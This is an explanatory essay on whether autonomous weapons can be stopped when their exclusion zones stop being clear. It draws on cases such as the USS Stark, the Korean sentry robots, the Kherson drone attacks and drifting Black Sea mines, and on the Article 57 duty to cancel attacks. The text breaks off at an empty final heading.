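# Whether an autonomous weapon can be stopped when its exclusion zone is no longer clear

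## What does an autonomous weapon take for granted about the area it is used in?

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Landmines fit this definition, as do the automatic guns that protect warships against missiles and a few types of drone that circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar. Armed forces accept most of these weapons on the condition that nobody except the enemy is in the area where the weapon operates. This can be true when the weapon is activated and stop being true an hour or a year later, while the weapon is still active. Whether anyone can then stop it depends on what its designers built into it, and often on whether anyone notices the change in time.

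The definition above is close to the one in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) issued in December 2025. It does not require artificial intelligence. A spring that gives way under a certain weight is enough, provided that the spring and not a person triggers the attack. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular types of arms. The draft that their Group of Governmental Experts had reached by December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. Shortly before the adoption, its chair explained that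 the definition depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose its designers had in mind, according to an automatic UN transcript of the session. The states have not yet turned this into law. In November 2026 they gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

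### What the user knows at activation

Activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no further human action to attack. Soldiers activate a mine roughly when they lay and arm it, and a missile that searches an area by itself when they launch it. The user learns everything they know about the people nearby at or before activation.

With most weapons, changes in the area after the decision to fire matter less, because the strike follows soon after and the aim is specific. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by Article 36, a British group that scrutinises weapons, explains that someone who fires an artillery shell chooses a place and a time, having judged that the target is there, while someone who activates an autonomous weapon chooses a type of target. The weapon's sensors collect data, a mechanism or computer compares the data with a stored pattern called the target profile, and the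 weapon attacks if they match. The profile may consist of a shape, a heat source, a radar signal, a sound or a weight.

The user chooses the target profile, and usually the area and period of operation, but cannot know in advance which object will trigger an attack, or exactly when and where, because that depends on what the weapon encounters. A faster computer or a better camera would not change this, since the purpose of such a weapon is to hit things whose position the commander does not know.

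A profile also only approximates the intended targets. Article 36 gives the example of pressure mines. A common anti-personnel mine explodes when something heavier than about 10 kg presses on it. It is meant for soldiers, but a toddler or a goat is also heavy enough to set it off. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of about 150 kg has a narrower profile because fewer things are that heavy, but a tractor or a school bus still exceeds it. Designers can narrow a profile further, but the weapon will then miss real targets whose readings fall slightly outside it. If they leave the profile broad, Article 36 concludes, the user may need stricter control over the setting in which the weapon operates.

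### Five kinds of empty area

An exclusion zone is an area that people or vehicles other than the intended targets have been ordered or warned to leave, that a barrier keeps them out of, or that the attacker presumes they will not enter. The exclusion-zone assumption is the user's belief, at activation, that anything in the area matching the target profile is a lawful target. *Post-Westgate SWAT* (Nyagudi, 2013), a self-published monograph, already put autonomous weapons that depend on the absence of friendly or neutral parties in a separate category from those that rely on electronic identification of friend and foe.

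At sea, the exclusion zone may be no more than an announcement. A government declares a stretch of water closed to civilian shipping and lays mines in it. A contact mine explodes when any ship's hull strikes it, whether the ship is a freighter or a destroyer, so the safety of civilian ships depends on their captains hearing the declaration and obeying it. The ICRC recounts that states agreed as early as 1907 on rules for automatic contact mines, some of which require the mines to become harmless once the user loses control of them.

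*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the fences, warning signs and landmarks that can surround minefields on land as substitutes for human supervision, which is impossible for a buried mine. An anti-vehicle mine depends on these substitutes almost entirely. Its pressure plate registers weight, so the fence has to keep out vehicles the mine is not meant to hit.

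Missile defence depends on reserved airspace. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that many warships carry as a last defence, applies three tests to an object on its radar, according to a 2017 SIPRI survey of autonomous weapons. It checks whether the object is coming closer, whether its present path will take it into what the gun protects, and whether its speed is within a set range. None of these tests identifies who is aboard. To keep airliners safe, the crews of air-defence systems generally enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft and mark out zones where firing is safe. Some larger systems also send an electronic query to approaching aircraft, but guns of the Phalanx type seldom have the equipment. A reply can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one does not prove that it is an enemy.

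Robotic sentry guns are meant for guarded border strips. The Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean company DODAAM, can reportedly detect a human-sized target 3 km away in daylight and 2.2 km away at night. It relies mainly on heat and movement, which do not distinguish a civilian from a soldier. SIPRI reports a dispute over whether anyone could lawfully let such a gun fire unsupervised. Those who think so point to places where it is reasonable to assume that no civilian is present, and their usual example is the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. That example is hypothetical, since the 1953 armistice forbids weapons in the zone and no army has fielded these guns there. According to the manufacturer, every user at the time had set the Super aEgis II so that a person must unlock it before it can fire. On the chair's account of the CCW definition, the gun would still seem to count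 as autonomous because it has an unsupervised mode.

An attacker may also simply treat a front-line area as empty of civilians. The weapon that comes closest to relying on this assumption is the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a British air-launched missile. Its operator can assign it a search area instead of a particular target, and must judge beforehand whether friendly forces, civilians or civilian objects might be inside. After launch, the missile looks for armoured vehicles with a high-resolution radar and reportedly rejects cars, buses and buildings. It distinguishes targets far better than a pressure plate does, but a friendly tank also fits its target profile. The assumption that the area is clear rests on the operator's information at launch, with no fence or broadcast to support it, and people on the ground may not have been told that the area was closed.

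### How much of the safety comes from the area

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose a target profile triggers an attack on 95% of the targets that come within range and on 2% of everything else. Suppose also that 100 objects pass the sensor once each, in three different mixtures of targets and other objects.

| Objects in the area | Expected attacks on targets | Expected attacks on non-targets | Share of attacks that are wrong |
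|---|---|---|---|
| 99 targets, 1 non-target | 94.05 | 0.02 | about 0.02% |
| 50 targets, 50 non-targets | 47.5 | 1.0 | about 2% |
| 1 target, 99 non-targets | 0.95 | 1.98 | about 68% |

The weapon is the same in every row, and only the number of targets, *t*, and non-targets, *n*, differ. The wrong share is 0.02*n* / (0.02*n* + 0.95*t*). To lower it in the bottom row to the middle row's 2% by improving the sensor, engineers would have to cut the rate of false triggers about a hundredfold, from 2% to 0.02%. A barrier that restored the even mixture of targets and non-targets would achieve the same reduction with the old sensor.

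Each non-target runs the same 2% risk throughout, but the number of people or vehicles exposed to it rises while real targets become scarce. In the top row, about one attack in 4,700 is wrong, so an army could use the weapon for years in well-kept zones, see no mistakes, and learn almost nothing about how it would perform in a crowded one.

The 2% figure is much too low for cruder weapons. A bus sets off a pressure mine about as reliably as a military truck does. If non-targets trigger the weapon at the same 95% rate as targets, the sensor does nothing to tell them apart, and the share of wrong attacks equals the share of non-targets in the area: 1%, 50% and 99%. Boulanin and colleagues likewise write that target profiles covering things both fighters and civilians use, such as certain vehicles, are especially worrying unless the user can reliably keep all civilian objects of that type out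 of the area.

### How armed forces use these weapons now

According to the ICRC, armed forces use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or where measures such as barriers keep civilians out. They typically use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. Many of the weapons stay fixed in one place, and a human operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception, and the ICRC treats them as one. Boulanin and colleagues overstated the level of supervision in 2020 when they wrote that all existing autonomous weapons operate under direct human supervision. They also say that supervising a landmine is impossible, and SIPRI had described Brimstone as operating in full autonomy once launched, with laser guidance as an option.

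*Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why defensive guns like the Phalanx have caused comparatively little alarm. They operate from a static position, so the user knows roughly where force will land. The user is beside them and can notice a change in the surroundings. Their target profile is also simple, a projectile in the sky. A weapon that flies off to search for targets lacks the first two advantages. In 2017, SIPRI's survey found only four loitering weapons in service that could find and attack targets on their own, all of them Israeli. One, the Harpy NG, could stay in the air for nine hours, and an assumption about who is on the ground may not hold for that long. The ICRC now lists offensive loitering weapons, swarms and a widening range of targets among the trends that are weakening the old limits.

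Boulanin and colleagues sort the ways of controlling autonomous weapons into three groups. Controls on the weapon itself restrict its targets, its area and period of operation, and its effects, and include features that switch it off. Controls on the environment keep civilians and other protected people away. Human supervision lets a person watch the weapon and intervene. An exclusion zone is a control on the environment, so when it fails, the other two kinds of control have to compensate, and they may be weak by then. They accept that a weapon aimed only at objects might not need a supervisor in some narrow circumstances, where the empty area and the weapon's own limits give enough certainty. The weapons that nobody supervises are therefore likely to be the ones that depend most on the zone.

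### Stopping a weapon that is already active

There are four ways to stop an autonomous weapon. An operator can send an abort command, which orders the activated weapon not to attack. The user or designer can set limits beforehand, so that the weapon stops attacking after a set time or when it crosses a geofence, a programmed boundary outside which it must not attack. The weapon can block the attack itself if its sensors detect signs that the area is no longer clear. A built-in mechanism can also destroy or disable the munition. These categories overlap somewhat, because a timer or an operator's order may well trigger the self-destruct mechanism.

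An abort command, a timer and on-board sensing need different amounts of information about the area. An abort command works only if someone learns that civilians, neutrals or friendly troops have entered and the connection to the weapon is working. If the enemy jams the connection, the weapon falls back on its lost-link behaviour, which is whatever its designers programmed it to do when it loses contact with the operator. A timer needs no information from the area, so it stops the weapon on schedule but no earlier if civilians enter. On-board sensing is meant to respond to the people or vehicles that enter, but if a bus already matches the target profile, the weapon needs some further sensor reading to tell the bus from a target.

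A fail-safe is a feature that brings a weapon to a harmless state when a condition of its use no longer holds or a part fails. Boulanin and colleagues give as examples functions that make the weapon stop, self-destruct or return to a set area when it malfunctions or operates outside its limits of time and place. These functions respond to the weapon's own location, operating time and condition, so they would not activate if a column of refugees walked into the zone while the weapon was working properly and within its limits.

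Three similar terms describe different built-in mechanisms. A self-destruct mechanism destroys the munition automatically, normally by blowing it up. Self-neutralisation makes the munition inoperable without destroying it, for instance by interrupting the firing circuit. Self-deactivation happens when an essential part, such as the battery, is irreversibly used up. It makes a good backup because no separate device has to work. The ICRC wants weapons that their users cannot switch off to have one of the other two mechanisms, with self-deactivation as a backup.

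Neutralising the targeting makes the weapon unable to select or attack anything further, but the explosive remains unless the weapon self-destructs. A mine with a dead battery will no longer attack a passing truck, but it still contains its charge and may endanger a farmer who strikes it with a plough or a child who takes it home. A drone that obeys an abort command still has to come down somewhere with its warhead. Self-destruction ends the targeting and disposes of the munition, but it does so by exploding, possibly among the people whose arrival made it necessary to stop the weapon.

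A fail-safe can fail to stop a weapon when it should (a missed stop) or stop an attack that was lawful and intended (a false stop). On a ship under missile attack, a false stop may get the crew killed. Making a fail-safe quicker to act usually reduces missed stops but increases false ones. Adding a second safeguard helps only to the extent that the two fail independently. If an abort command travels by radio and the geofence depends on satellite navigation, an enemy who jams both sets of signals disables both safeguards at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

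## How do areas that were meant to be empty stop being empty?

The assumption behind an exclusion zone can fail in six ways. People who were supposed to leave may have stayed. Others may enter or return. Neutral ships or friendly troops may pass through. The weapon itself may drift or fly out of the area. The area's status may change, for instance when a ceasefire begins or an army moves a boundary. The attacker's information may also have been out of date before anyone activated the weapon.

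In most of the documented cases, people aimed and fired the weapons, so the cases are evidence about zones rather than autonomy. They still matter for autonomous weapons because a person can look again before firing, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile and so depends more on the zone being empty.

### A neutral warship beside a declared zone

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq war, an Iraqi fighter pilot fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Iran had closed the central Gulf to foreign ships, and Iraq treated any ship there as hostile. It was dark, and the pilot chose the target using radar alone. *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reports that a joint US–Iraqi inquiry found the pilot "felt assured" that the ship was inside the zone and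 was therefore Iranian or helping Iran. An account by NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, adds that the pilot mistook the frigate for an Iranian oil tanker.

The two governments disagreed about where the Stark had been. The Americans put it 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone, using tracking data from the ship itself, a radar plane and two other ships. Iraq put it 20 to 25 miles further east, inside the zone. A separate Navy investigation from June 1987, which the US Navy (2018) released on request, placed the Stark "well outside" the war zones of both countries. The American account looks stronger because it rests on several sets of tracking data, though all of them came from the American side.

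The dispute matters less to the exclusion-zone assumption than it might seem, because in both versions the pilot relied on the zone instead of identifying the ship, which was neutral. If the Americans were right, the pilot was wrong about where the ship was. If the Iraqis were right, the ship had entered a zone that its government did not recognise, since the State Department insisted on freedom of navigation in those waters.

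The pilot learned the next day what the target had been. According to a U.S. Naval Institute timeline, the first missile left the aircraft 22.5 nautical miles from the target at 9.07 p.m. and hit at 9.09 p.m. That left about two minutes after launch to correct the mistake.

Americans were best placed to notice the problem earlier. More than an hour before the attack, the radar plane told the USS Stark that an aircraft, probably Iraqi, was flying in its general direction. At 9.03 p.m. a radar operator on the ship asked to send the aircraft a standard warning, and the officer in charge replied, "No, wait." The Stark sent its first warning at about 9.08 p.m., when one missile was already in the air. According to the Iraqi side, the pilot heard no warning.

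US Navy investigators found that the officers on watch aboard the Stark had also made an assumption, that the aircraft would fly past harmlessly. They had some reason to expect this, since the U.S. Naval Institute counts 330 similar Iraqi missions in the previous nine months, which struck 40 ships but no American warship. Everyone on the American side knew that the radar contact was a US frigate. The pilot would not have attacked if he had known this too, but there was no dependable way to tell him. Afterwards the two governments agreed on procedures to prevent a repetition, and kept them secret.

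Friendly forces face a similar danger, as when air-defence crews have shot down their own side's aircraft.

### The Korean sentry robots

*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) reports that engineers programmed the SGR-A1, a robotic machine gun developed by the South Korean company Samsung Techwin, to treat any human in the Korean Demilitarized Zone as an enemy. They assumed there were no civilians in the zone because it is so heavily fortified and most refugees from the North have to go around it through China.

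Sources disagree about how the robot was used. Velez-Green writes that South Korea reportedly tested it in the zone in 2010 and that several units were later in operation. Boulanin and Verbruggen write in SIPRI's 2017 survey, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, that the army never fielded it there but tried it in Afghanistan and Iraq, and had retired it by 2017. It is also unclear whether the robot could fire without a person's decision. Velez-Green cites several reports that it could, but Samsung Techwin denied this, and Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a robot that alerted an operator, who then decided whether to fire.

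South Korean civilians have lived in Daeseong-dong, a farming village in the southern half of the Korean Demilitarized Zone, since before the armistice, so the presumption that everyone in the zone is an enemy was never quite true. An army could place a gun where no villager goes, but it would then be relying on knowledge of that particular stretch of ground rather than on a general belief that the zone is empty.

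People also cross the zone. In July 2025, South Korean surveillance equipment detected a man near a stream there between 3 and 4 a.m. He was a North Korean civilian, according to Oelofse and Connor's *North Korean man makes rare direct land crossing to South* (2025), and unarmed, according to Michigan Public's *North Korean crosses the heavily fortified border to South Korea* (2025). He lay still for most of the day to avoid capture, and the thick forest sometimes made him hard to track. After dark, South Korean troops approached him, told him who they were when he asked, and led him out. The operation took about 20 hours.

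No robot was involved in the crossing, so it isn't evidence of how the SGR-A1 would have behaved. But the presumption built into the SGR-A1 would have been wrong about this man for the whole 20 hours. Surveillance crews noticed him early because this border is among the most closely watched in the world, and they still had trouble following him. Someone then had to talk to him to find out what he wanted.

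Arab News' *North Korean soldier held by Seoul after crossing land border* reports that North Korean soldiers also crossed the border, in August 2024 and October 2025. A defecting soldier is a harder case than a civilian because he looks like any other enemy soldier on camera, even though he has come to surrender. The SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised hands as surrender, but a soldier hiding in a wood may not raise his hands until he knows who is watching.

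### People who stay in the "red zone"

People can remain in an area after it is declared closed. Russian forces have attacked civilians with short-range drones along the Dnipro River in southern Ukraine since July 2024. UN Geneva (2025) describes attacks in the city of Kherson and 16 other localities over more than 100 km of riverbank. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that the attacks extended over 300 km by September 2025 (*UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure*, 2025). Brovko and Kovalenko of the Ukrainian news site Babel reported an official toll of almost 150 civilians killed and hundreds injured in the Kherson area.

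Telegram channels linked to the Russian units called the area a "red zone". One post warned that civilians moved there at their own risk and that "by definition, any movement is a target", according to JURIST, a legal news site quoting the commission's report. The attacks drove thousands of people out, according to a summary on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, but many others stayed.

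People operated these drones, and they knew who was there. The commission's report, published by the UN Human Rights Council (2025), found that the operators aimed through on-board cameras, that their footage shows they could clearly see their victims, and that the attacks were deliberate. It classed the attacks as war crimes. Kherson is therefore not a case of an honest assumption that turned out to be false, and better information would not have stopped the attacks.

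"Any movement is a target" is a target profile that an autonomous weapon could apply with a cheap motion sensor. A commander who activated such a weapon because the area had been declared a red zone would be wrong to assume it was empty. That assumption would be false from the start and would remain false for as long as residents stayed, which in this case was more than a year.

Such a commander might also find evidence that seems to support the mistake. JURIST reports that residents avoid going outside, wait for cloudy weather before they leave the house and hide under trees when they hear a drone. A surveillance flight on a clear day would therefore film streets that look emptier than the town is. The Korean defector also lay still during daylight. People in a dangerous area try not to be seen, so a lack of visible movement is least reliable as evidence of emptiness where attackers would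 most like to rely on it.

### A boundary that moves

In Gaza, the boundary of a closed area moved, leaving residents who had stayed where they were near or inside it. After the truce of October 2025, Israel marked the edge of the territory it controlled with a "yellow line" of spaced concrete blocks. *UN raises alarm over Israel's killings of Gazans near armistice line* (Farge, Reuters, 2026) reports that the army has often moved the blocks deeper into Hamas-controlled territory, and that a widened restricted zone on Israeli maps covers nearly two-thirds of Gaza. UN News (2025) reported in December that the blocks had moved within the past week and that people had fled again as a result.

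The UN human rights office verified 453 killings between the start of the truce and 5 February 2026, including 152 near the line. Of those 152 people, 50 were women or children. The office raised serious concerns that soldiers were shooting presumed civilians merely for being close to the line. Israel's military says its fire there is meant to stop militant threats. A later UN bulletin on ReliefWeb (2026) reported at least 224 people killed near the line or east of it by 27 February, and described the line as still unclear on the ground.

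Only some of the killings can be explained by the boundary. The office recorded at least 57 deaths in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, 34 of them far from the boundary, according to UN Palestine's *Israeli attacks on Gaza intensify amid surge of West Bank settler violence* (2026).

These reports describe gunfire by troops, shelling, air strikes and drones. UN News (2026) quotes a UNICEF spokesman on children struck by Israeli military quadcopters. None of the reports indicates that a weapon selected its own targets, so Gaza, like Kherson, provides evidence about zones meant to be empty but not about autonomous weapons.

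People living beside the line often did not know where it was, although the soldiers who moved the blocks did. Ajith Sunghay, who heads the UN human rights office for the Palestinian territory, said that nobody clearly knew where it began and ended or when it moved. An exclusion zone is supposed to give civilians a boundary they can keep away from, but they cannot do so if it moves without notice, however accurately the army has mapped it. By July 2026 the confusion had lasted at least nine months, and it was renewed each time soldiers moved the blocks.

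An autonomous weapon that used such a line as its geofence would apply the old boundary until its map was updated. It would then start to attack in streets where people were living the day before, while working exactly as its programmers intended.

A ceasefire can change an area's status without moving any boundary. A truck or tank produces the same sensor readings a minute before and a minute after a truce begins, so the weapon keeps attacking unless someone signals it to stop or its period of operation has ended. Minefields that remain active after a war ends are the familiar example.

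### Weapons that leave the area

Sometimes the area stays empty but the weapon leaves it. In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, drifting mines appeared in the western Black Sea. Russia's security service said that a storm had torn Ukrainian mines from their anchors off Odesa and other ports. Ukraine denied this and accused Russia of setting mines adrift. By the end of the month, Turkish navy divers had disposed of one mine near the Bosphorus, roughly 600 km south of Odesa, and Romanian forces had disposed of another off their coast. In September, a drifting mine blew a hole in a Romanian minesweeper but did not injure the crew.

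These mines were fully autonomous weapons, because nobody chose the minesweeper as a target. If the mines did break loose by accident, the people who laid them had assumed that a cable would hold each one inside a known field. Once the cable broke, warnings about that field were useless to ships elsewhere. The people who laid the mines could not see them at sea, and a simple contact mine cannot measure its own position. The first people able to notice a loose mine were the crews of passing ships, who were also in danger from it. The 1907 rules on contact mines already addressed this danger.

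A drone can also leave its area because of wind, a navigation fault or false satellite signals sent by an enemy. The ICRC lists this last cause, known as spoofing, among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. A spoofed drone may compute that it is still inside its boundary after it has left, because the false signals mislead the instrument that should detect the error.

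### Information that was already old

The best-known attack based on stale information took place on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Humans had selected the target, and no exclusion zone was involved. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that July that analysts had used a faulty method to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and that the databases meant to catch such mistakes did not show the embassy at its current address. The embassy had moved in 1996, so the records were about three years out of date, although any diplomat who had visited the building could have corrected them.

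For an autonomous weapon, the equivalent mistake concerns a whole class of objects. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that attacks utility trucks because enemy soldiers have been using them. Civilians fleeing the fighting may drive trucks of a similar shape. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned is a lawful target only while the army uses it to fight, so an intelligence report that was accurate on Monday may describe a refugee's truck by Thursday. If the commander activates the weapon on Thursday, it could attack the refugee even if nothing in the area changes after activation.

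Stale information is easy to confuse with people entering the area, because in both cases people are in an area that was assumed to be empty. A later observation can reveal people who entered after the weapon was activated, but if the information was already out of date at activation, an observer who compares the area with how it looked then will find nothing new.

### What each failure demands of a fail-safe

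The table sets out who or what could detect each failure, and what would then be needed to stop the weapon.

| Failure | Could an operator detect it? | Could the weapon detect it? | What stopping it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| People never left | Only by looking closely, since they may be hiding | Seldom, because nothing changes after activation | A thorough check before activation |
| People enter or return | Yes, if someone is watching | Only if its sensors can tell them from targets | Surveillance and a working abort command, or better sensing |
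| Neutral or friendly forces pass through | Yes, if they can reach the operator in time | Only if they send a signal that it can receive | A channel from them to the operator or the weapon |
| The weapon leaves the area | Often not, especially after losing contact | Yes, if it measures its position or the state of its mooring | An automatic cut-off in the weapon |
| The area's status changes | Yes, because commanders know of the truce or the new line | No, because the sensor readings stay the same | An order that reaches every active weapon, or a time limit |
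| The information was already old | Not until someone corrects it | No | Fresh information before activation |

An operator is most likely to learn that a zone is no longer clear when arrivals are visible or when there is a change in status, but must still stop the weapon in time. Velez-Green accepts that a person supervising a sentry robot would probably be unable to prevent the first wrongful shooting and could only switch the gun off before it shot more people. In the Stark case, another country's navy had the relevant information, so an abort link between the pilot's commanders and the missiles would have helped only if someone had first told the Iraqis, in less than two minutes.

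When a mooring breaks, the mine is better placed than any human to respond. A switch can react to the slack cable without a radio or any information about shipping, and detecting slack is a much easier engineering problem than recognising a civilian. The switch does not help with any of the other failures in the table.

Hidden residents and stale information are the hardest cases, because the zone may appear clear both to the operator and in the weapon's data. Nobody will then send an abort command, and a sensor that only detects change will miss people who were already there. A time limit still works, but it only limits how long they are in danger.

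## What must an attacker do, in law, when civilians turn up in the area?

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an attacker must stop an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The rule is fairly simple to apply when a pilot sees a school bus through the bomb sight. Lawyers disagree about what it requires of someone who activated an autonomous weapon hours earlier, is no longer watching, and may have no means of stopping it.

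### Civilians inside a declared zone

Declaring a zone does not change who may be attacked inside it. For war at sea, the usual reference is the San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement of the law that naval and legal experts completed in June 1994. Under its rules, a government that declares a zone keeps all its duties under international humanitarian law (IHL), and the same law applies inside the zone as outside. The zone may be no larger and last no longer than military necessity strictly requires. The government must announce its location, extent and duration, and must generally give neutral ships safe passage where the zone cuts across their normal routes. Under these rules, even if Iraq was right that the USS Stark was inside the Iranian zone in 1987, the frigate's position would not have settled whether the Iraqi pilot could lawfully attack it.

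On land, the equivalent of the announcement is a warning. Article 57 requires "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Under its last paragraph, no part of the article may be read as permission to attack civilians, so civilians who ignore a warning do not become lawful targets. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and neither staying at home after an evacuation order nor coming back to feed the animals counts as taking part. The Telegram posts telling residents of Kherson that they moved at their own risk therefore did not remove any of their protection.

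An international court held in 2009 that an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants case by case, based on the status of the people targeted in each incident. The case concerned Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. On appeal, his defence tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones in which they took place. The judges rejected that argument, as Sari (2026) recounts in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a working paper from the University of Exeter.

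Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a SIPRI study also entitled *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, report that some states presume any person or object in a defined area of heavy fighting, sometimes called a "kill box", to be a legitimate target. Other states and some campaign groups dispute that this is lawful. The study concludes that IHL does not expressly forbid using location as an indicator, but that relying on it alone is arguably not enough. A weapon that attacks anything moving in a closed area relies almost entirely on location.

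### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Most of its other duties apply before an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

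An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack in two cases. The first is when the target turns out not to be a military objective, or to have special protection, as a hospital does. The second is when the target is lawful but the attack would now cause excessive harm, for instance because a bus has stopped beside a tank.

The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the rule on stopping does not specify who must act. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if one of the triggers becomes apparent. According to Sari, a 1973 commentary on the draft explained that those who launch an attack needed their own rule because the planners' observations might prove partly wrong and circumstances might have changed profoundly since. The drafters therefore had in mind something like an exclusion zone that is no longer clear, but they pictured a person carrying out the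 attack and noticing the change.

The treaty's rule on stopping an attack also lacks the word "feasible", which limits the duty to verify targets. The ICRC's version of the customary rule includes it, requiring a party to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack. Many states define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. An army may therefore weigh the danger to a surveillance drone, or the need for it elsewhere, before sending it to look again.

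Article 57 has two limits that matter for autonomous weapons. First, it covers attacks from ships and aircraft on targets ashore, but sets a different standard for operations at sea or in the air. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert manual on cyber warfare, explains that attackers in those operations must take "all reasonable" precautions instead of all feasible ones. Second, neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol. In a talk published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, IIHL (2021), a speaker from the Israeli military said in a personal capacity that customary law requires every state to take certain precautions, but that states disagree about the exact scope and wording.

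### If nobody is watching

Read literally, the duty to stop might never apply to an unwatched weapon. If "apparent" means apparent to somebody able to act, nothing becomes apparent when a munition has no camera feed and no radio, and attackers who monitored their weapons least would have the lightest duty.

The rest of Article 57 partly closes this loophole. The ICRC reads it as requiring commanders to gather up-to-date information until the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, oppose a ban on autonomous weapons but hold that an attacker must make full use of any sensors that would improve identification. If a weapon can tell military from civilian aircraft, for example, they consider it unlawful to use it with the relevant sensors switched off where airliners might be present. On both readings, an attacker cannot avoid the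 duty by choosing not to look when looking is feasible.

Whether the attacker must use a weapon that somebody can watch and recall is still disputed. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report that some states and experts infer this requirement from the duties to take constant care and to cancel an attack. Opponents answer that the requirement could make "fire and forget" missiles unlawful, since nobody can recall them after launch. They also doubt that a supervisor adds much when the fighting moves at machine speed, and point to air-defence systems in which a computer may be better able than a person to take precautions.

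The missile comparison is a good argument against a universal duty of recall, but it only weakly supports leaving a weapon unsupervised for hours. A person has usually chosen the missile's target, and the flight is short. The attacker had about two minutes to reconsider after launching the Exocets that struck the USS Stark. When a munition searches for its own targets all morning, civilians have much more time to enter the area, and someone has more time to notice them.

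Under the British military manual, which Sari quotes, responsibility for precautions extends from commanders-in-chief down to individual soldiers, provided they have "any discretion in the way the attack is carried out". An operator with an abort button has such discretion. If the weapon has no abort command, nobody has discretion after activation, and responsibility stays with the person who activated it.

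Another possibility is that the weapon's sensors record children climbing out of a truck but no human receives the images. The ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful. If so, images that reach nobody would trigger no decision. In Sari's view, the law allows the weapon's software to apply the rule by breaking off the attack. Sari's approach protects the children better, provided the software can recognise them.

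### When an attack begins

The duty to cancel applies to an "attack", so its scope depends on when the attack begins. The definition in Additional Protocol I covers violent acts against the enemy, including defensive ones, but does not specify when an attack starts or ends.

In a hypothetical case, an army orders the residents of a district to leave, and a surveillance flight two days later finds the streets empty. At 8.00 an officer 30 km away activates a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles until it finds a target. Its target profile is the shape and heat of an enemy troop carrier. It begins searching the district at 8.20 and can continue until 14.00. At 11.00 a convoy of twelve trucks and buses drives in, carrying civilians who are fleeing fighting elsewhere. At 11.04 the munition detects the leading truck as a possible match. It selects the truck as its target five seconds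 later and hits it 15 seconds after that.

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe two ways of deciding when an attack starts. The first is to identify when a person or object comes into direct danger, which could be when the weapon selects them, detects them, or starts comparing sensor data with its target profile. The second is to identify the act that sets the attack off. Under the treaty rules on mines, placing a mine counts as using it, and activating an autonomous weapon is probably the nearest equivalent. A possible exception is a weapon that, like this one, is activated outside its area and begins to search only on arrival.

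| When the attack begins | Time from that moment until the truck is hit | Part of that time with the convoy in the district |
|---|---|---|
| Activation (8.00) | 3 hours 4 minutes 20 seconds | 4 minutes 20 seconds |
| Start of the search (8.20) | 2 hours 44 minutes 20 seconds | 4 minutes 20 seconds |
| Detection of the truck (11.04) | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Selection of the truck (five seconds later) | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |

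If the attack begins at activation or with the search, the army is carrying out an attack when the convoy arrives, and must stop it if the civilians' presence becomes apparent. If the attack begins at selection, there is no attack to cancel until 15 seconds before impact. The general duty of constant care applies before then, because it covers all military operations, but it is much vaguer than a duty to stop. In practice, only the weapon's software or an operator already watching the right screen could react in 15 seconds.

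Treating an attack as starting later has the opposite effect on the duties that come before it. If each strike is a separate attack, someone or something must verify each target separately, and a judgement made hours earlier may not cover a truck that has since arrived. Sari cites the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik for the point that treating every firing as its own attack would essentially rule out autonomous weapons. In 2019 the United States argued instead that one firing might be only part of an attack, and that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack at all.

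It is also unclear when an attack ends. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac suggest that it could end when the weapon is deactivated or destroyed, runs out of munitions or stops searching. If the officer pauses the search for the convoy and resumes it at noon, this may legally be the same attack. If the officer also changes the target profile, it may be a new attack that needs a fresh legal assessment.

### The ICRC's position

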